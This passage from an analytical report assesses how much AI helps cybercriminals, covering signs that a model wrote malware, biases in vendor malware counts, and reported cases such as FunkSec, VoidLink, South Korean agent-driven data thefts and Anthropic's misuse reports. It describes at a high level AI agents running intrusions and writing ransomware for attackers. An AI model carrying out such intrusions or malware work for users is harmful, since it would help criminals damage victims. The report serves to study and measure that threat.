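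Sperisen and colleagues caution that these tests cost much more to build and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. An agent that beats an inexperienced team might lose to a good one. To compare the agent with a mid-level hacker, testers would need to put human attackers against the same team, since the noise that gives an agent away might also give away many human attackers.

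## Judging malware samples collected in the wild

The malware that security companies collect shows what people have actually made, rather than what people and agents could do with AI, which is what tests on practice networks show. But an analyst first has to work out which samples a model wrote, and can rarely tell from the code alone.

### How analysts infer that a model wrote a sample

Scripts are the easiest samples to judge, because attackers distribute them as readable text. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. She notices scripts in which every function has an explanatory comment in the same format, sometimes with emojis. Such comments are good practice in ordinary software, but malware authors seldom write them.

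Compiling the program removes much of this evidence. An analyst can decompile it, turning it back into something like readable code, but *MASCOT-Android* (Li, S et al., 2026) notes that decompiled code lacks the original comments and variable names and can distort the program's logic. Log messages survive compilation, and Kaye treats them as a hint if they are all alike and in good English.

None of these signs proves that AI wrote a sample. Disciplined human programmers also write tidy code, and generic placeholder names appeared in malware long before chatbots because authors copied examples from the internet. As of November 2026, Kaye had not knowingly analyzed a sample in her current job that AI had written in full. She gave VoidLink as an example of such a program, which researchers first thought a team had written.

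Some leftovers are stronger evidence of AI use. The security company Arctic Wolf found numbered citation markers in malicious code, like those the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes a script from an intrusion on 3 June 2026 that still contained the model's example server name. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", and Huntress infers that the attacker had kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code ran.

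Evidence from outside the sample can be even better. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) compares the perfect English of a ransomware gang's code comments with the very basic English its members used elsewhere. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* mentions attackers who left behind their prompt logs and AI agent settings. Such logs can show which parts of the malware the model wrote, which the finished program cannot show.

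Automated detectors cannot yet replace this work. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested them on ordinary code from 77 models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. In one test, detectors had to separate human code from AI code, often in programming languages or kinds of software they had not been trained on. Every detector the researchers trained scored below random guessing.

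Another test used code that a person had written and a model had then completed or rewritten. The best detector labelled 58% of these programs as fully AI-written and only 39% as mixed. A count of AI-written malware made with such a tool would therefore include a lot of human work with some AI help. The test did not cover code that a model drafts and a person then cleans up.

### Why the catch leans towards careless authors

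An author who reads the code before using it will probably notice and remove an emoji or a stray citation marker. Collections of samples identified by these leftovers therefore overrepresent authors who didn't read the code, many of whom are beginners.

To illustrate how strong the bias could be, suppose that models wrote 500 pieces of malware for beginners and 500 for competent criminals, and that analysts recognise 60% of the beginners' programs but only 5% of the others. The analysts' sample would then contain 300 programs from beginners and 25 from competent criminals. Beginners would account for 92% of the sample, although only half of the malware was written for them.

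The bias also makes AI-written malware look worse than it is. If 50% of the beginners' programs work and 90% of the competent criminals' do, then 70% of all the programs work, but only 53% of the collected ones do.

Traces of a model in malware, such as emojis in the code, are evidence that the attacker used AI but only weak evidence that he was a novice, because skilled attackers are sometimes careless too. *AI malware: The claims are getting wilder, but the reality is more interesting* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, found so many emojis in a state hacking group's code that he could identify the model that had produced it. IBM's researchers found that Hive0163, a group linked to the Interlock ransomware, was using Slopoly, a remote-control program that a model had probably written. VPNCentral's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated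 malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack* reports that the attackers introduced it after entering the network by other means.

### Two collections and two percentages

Palo Alto Networks took 405 files that researchers already knew about and looked for them in its telemetry, the records that security products send back from the machines they protect. Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories for unknown files. It used search patterns called YARA rules to find traces of AI-written code and calls to AI models.

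| | Palo Alto Networks | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 405 files | 22,331 files |
| What got a file in | AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding | The file matched a rule for traces of AI |
| Period | Records from protected machines, December 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main result | 12 files (3%) appeared on customers' machines | Signature-based antivirus missed 39% (about 8,700) at collection |
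| Who was behind them | Judged all 12 to be genuine criminal activity | Tied 1.4% (about 310) to known groups or targeted attacks |

The 3% is the share of known files that reached one company's customers. The 39% is the share of files that were new to antivirus products that compare files with patterns from known malware. A stealer that a teenager uploads to a scanning service and never sends to anyone could count towards the 39%, but not towards the 3%. Neither figure is the share of all malware that models write, because neither company compared its files with all the malware of the period.

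The 3% is also a share of files, not of victims. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, turned up at more than 50 organisations but counts the same as a file seen on a single computer.

Signature scanners are likely to miss a lot of AI-written code, even if its author has no skill, because these scanners look for known text. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared generated scripts with real ones and found that the generated code often differed a lot in its text but still behaved as intended.

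Missing signatures need not leave a computer unprotected. When Arctic Wolf ran some of its samples in a laboratory, its own product blocked most of them before they could start. One version of the FunkSec gang's ransomware appears in both Check Point Research's report and Palo Alto Networks' collection. Only three antivirus engines recognised it when somebody first uploaded it to VirusTotal, but it triggered alerts on the machines that Palo Alto Networks protected. (Some of those alerts may have come later, after the file had become known.)

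### What the 3% leaves out

Palo Alto Networks published its analysis in August 2026, but its records from customers' machines stop in June 2025. The records predate Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the downloadable GLM-5.2, so they contain no evidence of what attackers have done with those models.

The company searched for exact copies of the files on its list. If an attacker had a model produce a slightly different program for each victim, none of those versions would match. This is a serious gap in a study of AI-written malware, because models make one-off programs easy to produce. The search would have missed the script that Huntress found. Mascellino (2026), in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, reports that nobody had seen the script before and that it is unlikely to reappear in the same form.

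Palo Alto Networks also sees only its own customers, which are organisations that pay for protection. Arctic Wolf's collection includes programs for stealing from gamers, whose home computers would not be in those records. The finding that 97% of the files never appeared on a customer's machine is sound, but it does not establish the company's further claim that they exist only in research settings.

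The collection's broad entry rules lower the percentage. Its largest group is researchers' demonstrations, which nobody meant to use against a victim. Palo Alto Networks doesn't give the size of that group, but if demonstrations and security tests made up 300 of the 405 files, the 12 would be 11% of the remaining 105.

But most of the families among the 12 are poor examples of AI-written malware. One file was included because it arrived with AI-themed bait. The set also includes Rhadamanthys, a well-known stealer delivered at the end of an "AI-enabled" infection chain. FunkSec is the only one of the five families where the company cites several researchers who judged that a model wrote part of the malware itself.

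The study's text counts seven FunkSec variants, but its list of samples has eight, and only eight brings the total to 12. The same eight files are in the list that Check Point Research published on 10 January 2025. This match is expected because the study searched for known files, so it doesn't show how many other versions the gang used.

The text also treats the pace of this work, seven builds in six days, as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, because the builds shared most of their code, and a programmer can change one line and rebuild a program several times in an afternoon.

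### What the 39% leaves out

Arctic Wolf's number is larger but less thoroughly checked. Rules that look for emojis account for about two-fifths of its matches, and its analysts examined 92 files by hand, or 0.4% of the total. They favoured files with unusual behaviour and distinctive clues about the author rather than choosing at random. More than half of a hand-reviewed subset had "deepseek" in the filename, which could partly reflect how the analysts chose the files.

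Some of the files that antivirus products missed may not be dangerous. A harmless script with emojis could match a rule and end up in a repository because somebody was suspicious of it. If a fifth of the 22,331 files were harmless and every scanner correctly ignored them, the miss rate for the real malware would be 24%, not 39%. Some of the malicious files also could not work. A few tried to load a well-known Windows hacking program as if it were a Python library, and crashed before doing any harm.

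Arctic Wolf links a jump in samples to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its monthly count rises from 155 in February to 1,441 in March, but the data begin after the release, so there is no pre-release count to compare with. From March onwards the count moves between about 1,300 and 2,500 a month and ends below its March level, so this collection doesn't show AI bringing in a growing number of authors.

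Arctic Wolf could connect 1.4% of the files to somebody it already tracked, and it says that the overwhelming majority came from "unknown or lower-skill actors". An unknown author may still be skilled, and Arctic Wolf itself explains that AI makes authors harder to identify by making their code look alike. The label is therefore poor evidence that novices wrote nearly all of the files.

Arctic Wolf and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against malware, and each draws a conclusion that suits its business. Arctic Wolf describes a widening threat that layered defences can handle, while Palo Alto Networks stresses that its existing products already stop everything in its collection. Their counts are more trustworthy than their conclusions because other researchers could check many of the files.

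Two counts more recent than the two large collections found no wave of advanced AI-written malware. Sophos staff tagged 86 customer cases between July 2025 and June 2026 as involving AI, but only 34 held up on review, and nearly all of those involved fake copies of AI products. Recorded Future (2026) places most of the AI-enabled malware it observed in the first half of 2026 at the low to middle stages of its own maturity scale. Like the large collections, these counts can include only what their analysts recognised.

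### FunkSec as a test of low-skill authorship

FunkSec is the best-documented case of apparent beginners using AI to write ransomware. The gang opened a website for leaking stolen data in December 2024 and listed more than 85 victims that month, more than any other ransomware group.

Check Point Research thought most of the people involved were inexperienced. One of them asked on a criminal forum what hackers do with leaked data. The most prominent member posted screenshots that revealed his location, and left them up after an associate warned him. Some had been active as hacktivists, but as a group they seem closer to low-level attackers than to mid-level ones.

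The evidence that the gang used AI is fairly good. It includes the contrast in their English, their own posts linking the ransomware to AI, and their release of a chatbot for criminal use. They said AI accounted for only about 20% of their operations, according to *Decrypted* (Zezula, 2025), an account of the gang's end by a researcher at Gen, the company behind Avast antivirus. None of this identifies the model that wrote the ransomware, but it must have been one from 2024 or the first days of 2025.

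The program had the main functions of ransomware, in that it could encrypt files, leave a note and try to switch off the victim's defences. Check Point Research found the code oddly repetitive, with one routine for encrypting folders called from five places. Zezula found that the samples "mostly fail to work", and some depended on downloading a picture for the victim's desktop from a public website. On the ladder of tests described earlier, FunkSec's code compiled and ran but often failed to do the intended harm.

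The long list of victims doesn't necessarily contradict this, because most of them were probably not attacked with the ransomware. The first victims appeared on 4 December, and the first known sample of the finished program reached VirusTotal on 31 December. Zezula assumes that the gang at first only stole data and threatened to publish it. He counted 113 victims on the website in all, so fewer than 30 can date from the months when the program is known to have existed.

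Even those numbers come from the gang. Check Point Research found that some of the gang's "leaks" recycled data from earlier hacktivist campaigns, and The Record noted that none of the alleged victim companies it described had publicly confirmed an attack. The gang sometimes asked for as little as $10,000. Its last known victim dates from 15 March 2025, and by July Avast's researchers considered the ransomware dead and had released a free tool for victims to recover their files.

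FunkSec is therefore good evidence that AI helped people with little skill produce a new ransomware program and keep changing it, but not that AI made them as effective as a mid-level gang. The uplift is harder to judge because nobody knows whether they would otherwise have rented ransomware, and a rented program might have let them do more damage.

A reader can easily mistake the FunkSec case for four separate pieces of evidence, because Check Point Research, Avast, Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky all describe the same gang. Kaspersky (2026) reported that language models can now generate "substantial portions" of malicious software, and its two examples were FunkSec and RevengeHotels, a 2025 campaign in which attackers had a model write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware. Kaspersky released these findings on 30 July, and reprints such as Gadget's *AI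 advances malware threat* (2026) repeated them in August. Kaspersky gives no count of AI-written malware, and the millions of blocked attacks in its release are web threats of every kind.

Arkanix, a second case from Kaspersky's researchers, ended almost as quickly as FunkSec. The stealer, whose developer probably used a language model, went on sale in late 2025 in basic and premium versions, with a control panel for customers. The developer closed the service's channels after two months, according to ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026). AI may make it cheap to start such a business, but it is unclear why this one stopped.

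### Do beginners fail or learn?

Expel and Arctic Wolf draw nearly opposite lessons from beginners' bad code. Expel's Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry attack in 2017, tried to get malware from a model as if he knew nothing about the subject, and reports that "you tend to get malware that just doesn't work". When he acted as a moderately skilled attacker, the programs used very common techniques that antivirus software was likely to catch. When he used his full expertise, he worked a little faster than usual but learned nothing new.

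Arctic Wolf also found broken programs but regards them as a stage of learning. It says novices change their requests, paste in the new output and keep failing until something works.

Expel's post doesn't name the models Hutchins used or give the number of attempts, and he described his tests in April 2026, before several much stronger models came out. An expert pretending to be a beginner may also give up earlier than a real beginner who badly wants the program. The post also argues that models cannot reason or plan well enough to carry out an attack without human direction. That claim is out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded on AISI's hardest network.

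Arctic Wolf's evidence has a different gap, because it doesn't show that beginners learn. The collection contains both broken and working programs, but an analyst would have to follow the same author from one to the other. Arctic Wolf does trace six generations of a stealer called NyxStealer, which improved steadily, but its makers seem to have understood the business well and refined the code themselves. Authors who gave up leave no later samples, so nobody can tell from the files how common they are.

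Both accounts can be true if Expel's describes a single attempt and Arctic Wolf's describes many. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of getting a working program from each attempt. Most of the output is rubbish, as Expel says, but after 20 independent attempts the beginner has a 64% chance of at least one working program, as Arctic Wolf's account would predict.

Retrying fixes only the faults that the malware's author can see. FunkSec released new versions within days of each other, and the samples still mostly failed. Expel's view therefore fits faults that appear only on a victim's machine, while Arctic Wolf's fits those that appear on the author's own screen. AI agents strengthen Arctic Wolf's view because they can make the 20 attempts by themselves.

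The intrusion that Huntress investigated in June 2026 is a small example of an attacker using a script that worked despite its visible faults. The script mapped the organisation's network, listing its users and computers, and it worked when Huntress ran it in a laboratory, but it was clumsy. It tried five ways of finding the network's central server, where a human programmer would have chosen one or two, and it produced a colourful report of its findings that the attacker had probably not asked for.

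AI made no further visible contribution to the attack. The attacker had logged in with stolen credentials, and he used existing tools to copy data out and search for more. Well-known tools could already do the mapping too, so the script probably gave him little he could not have had without AI. Its main advantage was that no antivirus product had a signature for it, but Huntress could still reconstruct the whole script from records Windows had kept.

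## Judging reported criminal cases

Investigators can rarely tell from a malware sample who made it. But when police arrest a suspect, or an AI company reads a banned customer's conversations, they can sometimes learn how skilled the person was before using AI, what he asked the model for and whether anyone paid him. Criminal cases are therefore the best place to look for unskilled people whom AI has turned into competent attackers. They are also easy to misread, because most people know them from headlines about an amateur and a very large number.

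### Four questions for any case

The same four questions help in judging each reported case: what could the attacker do before using AI, what did the AI do, did the attack succeed end to end, and who is the source for these claims?

Judging how much AI helped a suspect requires knowing how well they could hack before using it. Journalists often describe suspects by age, degree or occupation, which are poor guides to hacking ability. Better indicators are whether the suspect had broken into systems before and whether they could repair a tool that failed. If nobody knows, the case cannot show that AI makes novices more capable, however much damage the suspect did.

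In a reported criminal case, the AI may have written malware, run the intrusion, sorted the stolen data or drafted the ransom note. If it ran the intrusion with existing tools, the case is evidence about AI agents, not about AI-written malware.

An extortionist succeeds when a victim pays, a ransomware seller when a customer pays, and a vandal when the service goes down. The size of a ransom demand shows only how much the attacker hoped to get.

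Investigators see different parts of a case. Police can question the suspect and search his computer, but they usually announce a case before any court has tested the evidence. An AI company can read the prompts but may never learn what happened to the victim. A security company may have the code but know nothing about the person behind it.

| Question | Fairly strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
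| What could he do before? | Work history, earlier attacks, the questions he asked the model | Age, degree, the word "amateur" |
| What did the AI do? | Conversation logs, project files | Tidy code, boasts |
| Did the attack succeed end to end? | Payment records, confirmation from the victim | A ransom demand, a price list |
| Who says so? | Two parties who saw different evidence | Many outlets with the same briefing |

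### A ransomware seller who seemed to need AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller based in Britain who had been active on criminal forums since at least January. He charged $400 for a ransomware program, $800 for a fuller kit with control software, and $1,200 for a tool that was supposed to hide programs from antivirus products. Anthropic judged that he could not have written the encryption or fixed bugs without Claude. The report does not name the Claude model he used, but its date rules out anything newer than mid-2025.

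Anthropic was in a good position to judge the seller's ability because it could see what he asked for. However, someone can rely heavily on a model without needing it. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well and still left most of the coding to Claude. The two men presumably differed in the kind of help they asked for when something broke. Anthropic publishes no extracts from the seller's conversations, so readers have to trust its assessment.

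The evidence that the ransomware worked is weaker. Anthropic calls it "capable" and lists its functions, but reports no test on a defended machine and names no buyer or victim. FunkSec's ransomware also had the main functions, but most samples of it failed. A price list shows only that someone offered the program for sale, and even a completed sale would be little more evidence that it worked.

Suppose that half of all such kits work. If buyers cannot test a kit before paying, broken kits sell as well as working ones, and a sale leaves the chance that this one works at 50%. A returning customer is better evidence. If buyers of working kits are three times as likely to come back, a repeat purchase raises the chance to

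3 / (3 + 1) = 75%.

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any product that customers can't test before buying. Reviews on a criminal forum don't help when the seller's friends write them.

A ransomware seller's job is done once the buyer pays, but the buyer still has to break into a company, encrypt its files and collect a ransom. The case could therefore be an end-to-end success for the seller without providing evidence that any ransomware attack succeeded.

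In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old on suspicion of using generative AI to create a virus that would encrypt data and demand a ransom. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that this was believed to be Japan's first such case. The suspected offence was making the program, so the arrest is not evidence that it worked.

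The British case supports the conclusion that a person who apparently could not write ransomware used AI to produce something that looked good enough to advertise. AI gave him real uplift in making a product. However, he could have tried to resell other people's ransomware without AI, so it may have raised his income little or not at all.

### VoidLink and the team that wasn't there

VoidLink is a malware framework (a set of programs that work together) with parts designed for cloud systems. Researchers at the security company Check Point at first thought an advanced group had built it. Then they found project files that its developer had left exposed on a server, including schedules for three development teams covering more than 30 weeks of work.

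According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the project probably began in late November 2025, and a test record shows it had more than 88,000 lines of code by 4 December. It already had a working implant, the part of the malware that stays on a victim's machine and receives commands. Check Point concluded that an AI model had written the plan and nearly all the code, probably for one person.

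This is much better evidence of AI authorship than emojis in a script. The researchers compared the developer's instructions with the finished code and found a close match. They also gave the leaked specifications to a model in the same kind of coding software, and it started to produce similar code.

Check Point, however, describes VoidLink as the work of a capable developer using AI. He supplied the initial guidelines and a small existing codebase. A developer working this way also tests the product, joins the parts together and corrects the specifications. When Check Point repeated the process, it skipped the design stage because it already had the documents. The repeat run therefore shows that a model can turn a detailed plan into code, but not that a novice could have obtained or recognised a good plan.

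The model wrote the 30-week schedule, and no human team ever tried to meet it. The early version, which took one week, was also only the start of a project that kept growing. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made malware development 30 times as fast. Estimating the speed-up would require knowing how long this developer took to do similar work without AI.

The line count is also weak evidence of capability. About 88,000 lines in a week is more than 12,000 a day, far more than a person could write or even read carefully, but a language model can easily produce long code, and a shorter program might have done the same job. The working implant is more important, though it still falls short of end-to-end success because Check Point reports no victim.

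VoidLink is good evidence that AI can multiply a skilled person's output. It also shows that attribution can be wrong. Before the leak, an investigator would have attributed it to a well-funded team, and nobody would have recorded it as AI-written malware.

### The South Korean data thefts

On 26 October 2026, Seoul police announced a case against seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data and other records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. The group allegedly used AI tools against 60 of the organisations, according to *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), a Korea Times article based on reporting by the Yonhap news agency.

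Several headlines presented the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, as an outsider to computing. One example is *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026), roughly "'Anyone can hack' becomes reality: non-specialist steals 8.2 million personal records with AI". The word translated as "non-specialist" here means someone who did not take a degree in the subject. This was true of the man, who had studied arts and sports and told investigators that he had learned hacking from YouTube and blogs.

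He had also carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, according to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). Three years of paid practice at breaking into systems makes him at least a mid-level attacker, closer in background to the penetration testers in Yu and colleagues' trial than to someone who cannot program.

#### How much faster did he become?

The thefts began in September 2025, and at first he used a tool that scans websites for weaknesses. From the end of August 2026 he used a coding agent and an autonomous penetration-testing system, and broke into 60 companies in the 44 days from 31 August to 13 October. If about 30 of the roughly 90 intrusions fell in the previous twelve months, the rates were

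60 / 44 ≈ 1.36 a day with the agents, and 30 / 365 ≈ 0.08 a day before.

The later rate is about 17 times the earlier one. At the old pace he would have managed about four intrusions in 44 days, so luck is not a plausible explanation for 60. Several other things could account for part of the rise:

- He may have picked easier victims. His choice of targets became indiscriminate once he was using AI in earnest, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*.
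- Police may have missed some of the earlier intrusions. Only 15 victims had reported a theft, and software that records its own work may leave fuller evidence than a man working by hand a year before.
- He may have spent months finding weak websites and only exploited them in September.
- Some victims may have shared a supplier. They included 21 golf courses and 12 private academies, and one flaw in common software could have exposed several at once.
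- He may have had more time, or been in a hurry. Police arrested five alleged accomplices between July and September.
- Ordinary automation in the new tools may have done some of the work, with the language model adding less than the total suggests.

It is possible to check how much some of these explanations would matter.

| Assumption about the twelve months before the agents | Rate afterwards, compared with before |
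|---|---|
| 30 intrusions, spread over the whole year | 17 times |
| Police found only half, so there were really 60 | 8 times |
| There were 30, but he was active for only half the year | 8 times |
| There were 60, and he was active for only half the year | 4 times |

If he also worked twice as many hours a day in the final weeks, the last figure falls to about two per hour of work. Removing most of the increase takes several generous assumptions together, so the agents probably made a large difference. But the 17-fold increase in intrusions does not show that AI had a 17-fold effect. If he had already used AI a little before August, the comparison instead understates its full effect.

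It is hard to tell whether an attacker's move to easier victims is part of AI's effect. Someone working by hand might ignore a small golf club because it is not worth an afternoon's work, but an agent makes it worth trying. The change of targets counts as AI's effect if that is why the attacker made it, but not if he simply became less selective.

#### Many break-ins, almost no money

The group demanded 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 organisations. Only one paid, and it sent 300,000 won, a little over $200. The operation stole data on a large scale but failed almost completely at extortion, unless the group also made money in ways that the police have not described.

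Some AI-assisted extortionists demand more. In 2025, Anthropic found that one criminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, with demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000. He had written the agent a guide to his preferred methods, which suggests he was not a beginner. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid him.

The number of intrusions is also a poor measure of the harm in South Korea. Three insurance sellers and three funeral-service companies together lost 4.65 million records, more than half of the total. The published accounts give no dates for those six thefts. If they happened before August, the 60 later intrusions added many victims but fewer than half of the stolen records.

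Nearly all of this information comes from one police force, and no court has tested it yet. According to 박, the first charges cover about 900,000 records from the 15 companies that had reported thefts, so the larger totals rest on the police's own investigation. The police concluded that AI makes large-scale hacking possible without a professional organisation. The case supports this, although it involved seven suspects rather than a lone hacker. The police also concluded that AI lowers the barrier to entry, but the case is poor evidence for that because a suspect who used to work as a mock attacker already had hacking skills.

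The reports describe agents that broke into companies and a group that took the companies' data, so this case isn't mainly about AI-written malware either. The agents probably wrote some code, but the police's central claims would be the same if the agents had run only existing programs.

A separate set of attacks that autumn shows how easily people can overlook the skill hackers had before using AI. Hackers exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, and officials believed they had used the same penetration-testing system. President Lee Jae Myung said it had become possible to hack with AI "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). He may be right, but no one had publicly identified the bank hackers when he spoke. Microsoft has linked the same system to a Chinese-connected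 group that attacked hundreds of organisations, so using it does not suggest that a hacker is a beginner.

Young people in South Korea were also stealing data on this scale before such agents were common. Two middle-school pupils allegedly took the records of 4.62 million users of Seoul's public bicycle service over two days in June 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Teenagers charged over public bike service breach that exposed 4.62 million records*. AI had no reported role in the theft, yet the pupils took more than half as many records as the later group took from some 90 organisations. This is a reason not to infer AI's contribution from the size of a theft.

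### The Japanese schoolboy and ChatGPT

In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. They accuse him of cancelling 46,812 accounts between 5 p.m. and 8.46 p.m. on 4 November 2025. He used ChatGPT to create the program for the attack, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). The reports do not name the ChatGPT model, but it cannot have been newer than November 2025.

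The boy had begun to program at about the age of ten, and police say he found the flaw in the service himself by studying its network traffic. Finding an unknown weakness in a live commercial system is beyond a low-level attacker as defined here, so in this narrow area he was at least mid-level, despite his age. The case is therefore not a clear example of a chatbot enabling a child to do a professional's work.

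His own reported account gives the AI an even smaller part. Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the code for cancelling accounts himself, but it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT and finished it in a different programming language. On this account, he already had a working attack and ChatGPT made it faster. A suspect might overstate or understate his own skill, and it is unclear from the police description how much of the program ChatGPT wrote, but the saved conversations would show this.

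Even a gain in speed alone could have mattered. The attack cancelled about 207 accounts a minute. If the boy's original program had been ten times slower, it would have needed nearly 38 hours to cancel as many, and the company would have had much longer to stop it. The company did notice and block him, but he continued. The uplift therefore depends on the original program's speed, which is not in the reports.

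The attack succeeded end to end if its aim was disruption. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the company took the service offline for more than a month to repair its systems and refund customers. The boy admitted the allegations and said he had no grudge against the company. He did not have to collect a ransom, launder money or move through a network, so his attack had far fewer stages than an extortionist's.

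### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger set of cases, drawn from activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the stronger Fable or Mythos models, so the cases probably understate what the same attackers could do with the best models.

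Anthropic judges uplift by the extra harm that AI made possible, and looks at it in terms of speed, scale and depth. It does not define the three precisely. A natural reading is that speed concerns how quickly an attack moves, scale how many targets it reaches, and depth how far the attacker gets into each one. Sorted in this way, some of its figures look like this:

| Attackers | Speed | Scale | Depth |
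|---|---|---|---|
| A lone hacktivist | A campaign of about a month on stolen AI accounts | 42 targets | Inside at least 14, with a 15,000-message mailbox among the stolen data |
| Suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters | About three hours from one stolen login token to full control of a cloud system | Data from about 200 organisations through one supplier | More than a terabyte from one victim |
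| A Chinese-speaking spying group that included students | More than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month | About 50 targets | Access to a retailer's live systems |
| A Russian-speaking criminal who turned to AI companies | About 30 companies attacked in four days | The same 30 | Never reached the unreleased Claude model he wanted |

The three measures are useful because one can rise without the others. The South Korean suspect increased his scale enormously, but there is little sign that he got more out of each victim. The attacker in the last row worked quickly across many targets but missed his stated goal, although he had earlier stolen working AI credentials from one company.

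All of these figures describe what people did with AI, but measuring uplift also requires an estimate of what they could have done without it. Anthropic relies on judgement for this, saying that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be correct, but nobody measured it. The South Korean case has problems, but it is better evidence of uplift because it includes the same man's results before and after he adopted the agents.

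#### Were any of them novices?

The most interesting candidate is the hacktivist, a single French-speaking person who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. He published stolen data and built a search service for looking up people linked to the political movement he opposed. That is end-to-end success for someone who wants to expose his opponents. Anthropic cites the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats.

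The report gives little evidence that the hacktivist started at a low level. He built his own scanning tool, managed a group of AI agents and used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw. The exploit worked on at least four websites. Claude may have supplied all the expertise, or he may have been a good programmer with strong political views. "Hacktivist" describes a motive, and people with that motive range from schoolchildren to professionals.

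The label "student" is just as unreliable. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates studying computing and communications, and one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. They may have been inexperienced by the standards of a state agency, but they did not depend on tools made by others.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates look like mid-level criminals with a lot of extra labour. They often gave the AI a broad goal and let it study the victim's systems, write scripts and try again until it finished. Anthropic says the operators may not have understood each system they entered. This could mean they lacked the knowledge, or only that they no longer needed to use it. Vague prompts are therefore weak evidence of low skill, since an expert may also give a capable agent short instructions.

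Even with AI, these affiliates were careless. One of them exposed his own server's address and several passwords, and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's systems. Investigators could use such mistakes against him no matter how well the agents worked. The evidence of income is also thin. One attacker claimed that two companies paid him $2,000 and $5,000. He had also broken into and extorted both companies, but these payments were rewards for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reports them only as his claim.

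Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases are strong evidence for a narrower claim, that attacks which used to need a team no longer need one. A team supplies labour as well as skill, and these attackers may have lacked only the labour. To show that AI replaces skill, Anthropic would need to describe what some of them had tried and failed to do before they had Claude. According to its own analysis, a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, which is another reason for caution.

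Google reported a different kind of case in May 2026, a criminal exploit that it believed AI had developed. This matters because many novices get stuck at writing exploits. But even if Google is right, the people who held the exploit might have been able to write or buy one without AI, in which case AI saved them time or money without giving them a new ability.

AI companies have mixed motives for publishing such cases. Admitting that criminals used its product goes against a company's interest, which makes the admission more believable. But the admission also advertises how capable the product is and how well the company monitors its customers. These motives give little reason to doubt that the events happened, but they do justify checking descriptions such as "unprecedented" more carefully.

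### The attempts nobody sees

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for a warning, but it gives a poor estimate of how often AI helps criminals. The company's study of 832 banned accounts covers far more cases, but it too includes only people the company caught.

Suppose reports describe 50 successful attacks in a year by novices using AI. If 100 novices tried, half of them succeeded, and AI has made beginners dangerous. But the same 50 reports could appear if 50,000 tried and one in a thousand succeeded, in which case most beginners still fail. If the next year brought 100 successes, each novice might have become twice as likely to succeed, or twice as many might have tried.

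The people who fail in these cases had already succeeded at something. The South Korean group failed to collect its ransoms after it had broken into dozens of companies. The criminal who wanted an unreleased model had already robbed another AI company. If a teenager's ransomware never runs, there is no victim to report it, and the Seoul investigation began only because one company filed a complaint in June.

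Some successes are also missing from the reported cases. About 75 of the South Korean victims had not reported a theft when the police announced the case, and some may not have known about it. Check Point Research learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer was careless, and asks how many other AI-built frameworks left no such traces. These missing successes make AI-assisted crime look rarer than it is, even though each attempt looks more likely to work when failures go unreported. Nobody knows how many successes or failures are missing, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

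AI companies could narrow the gap in the evidence by counting the malicious projects that customers start on their systems and then abandon. The count would still be uncertain, because someone who stops asking for help may have given up, switched to another model or gotten what they needed. Attempts made with a downloaded model may leave no record outside the user's own computer.

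## Turning the evidence into a rating

In RAND's trial almost nobody with a 2025 chatbot finished the harder attacks, while in late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network by itself. Both results are correct, and no single score can express both. A verdict such as "AI is now as good as a mid-level hacker" also leaves out everything a reader would need to check it. A usable rating takes a longer form:

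*With this model and this access, a person of this level achieves this outcome against this kind of target, this often and at this cost, compared with this baseline.*

### The parts of a rating

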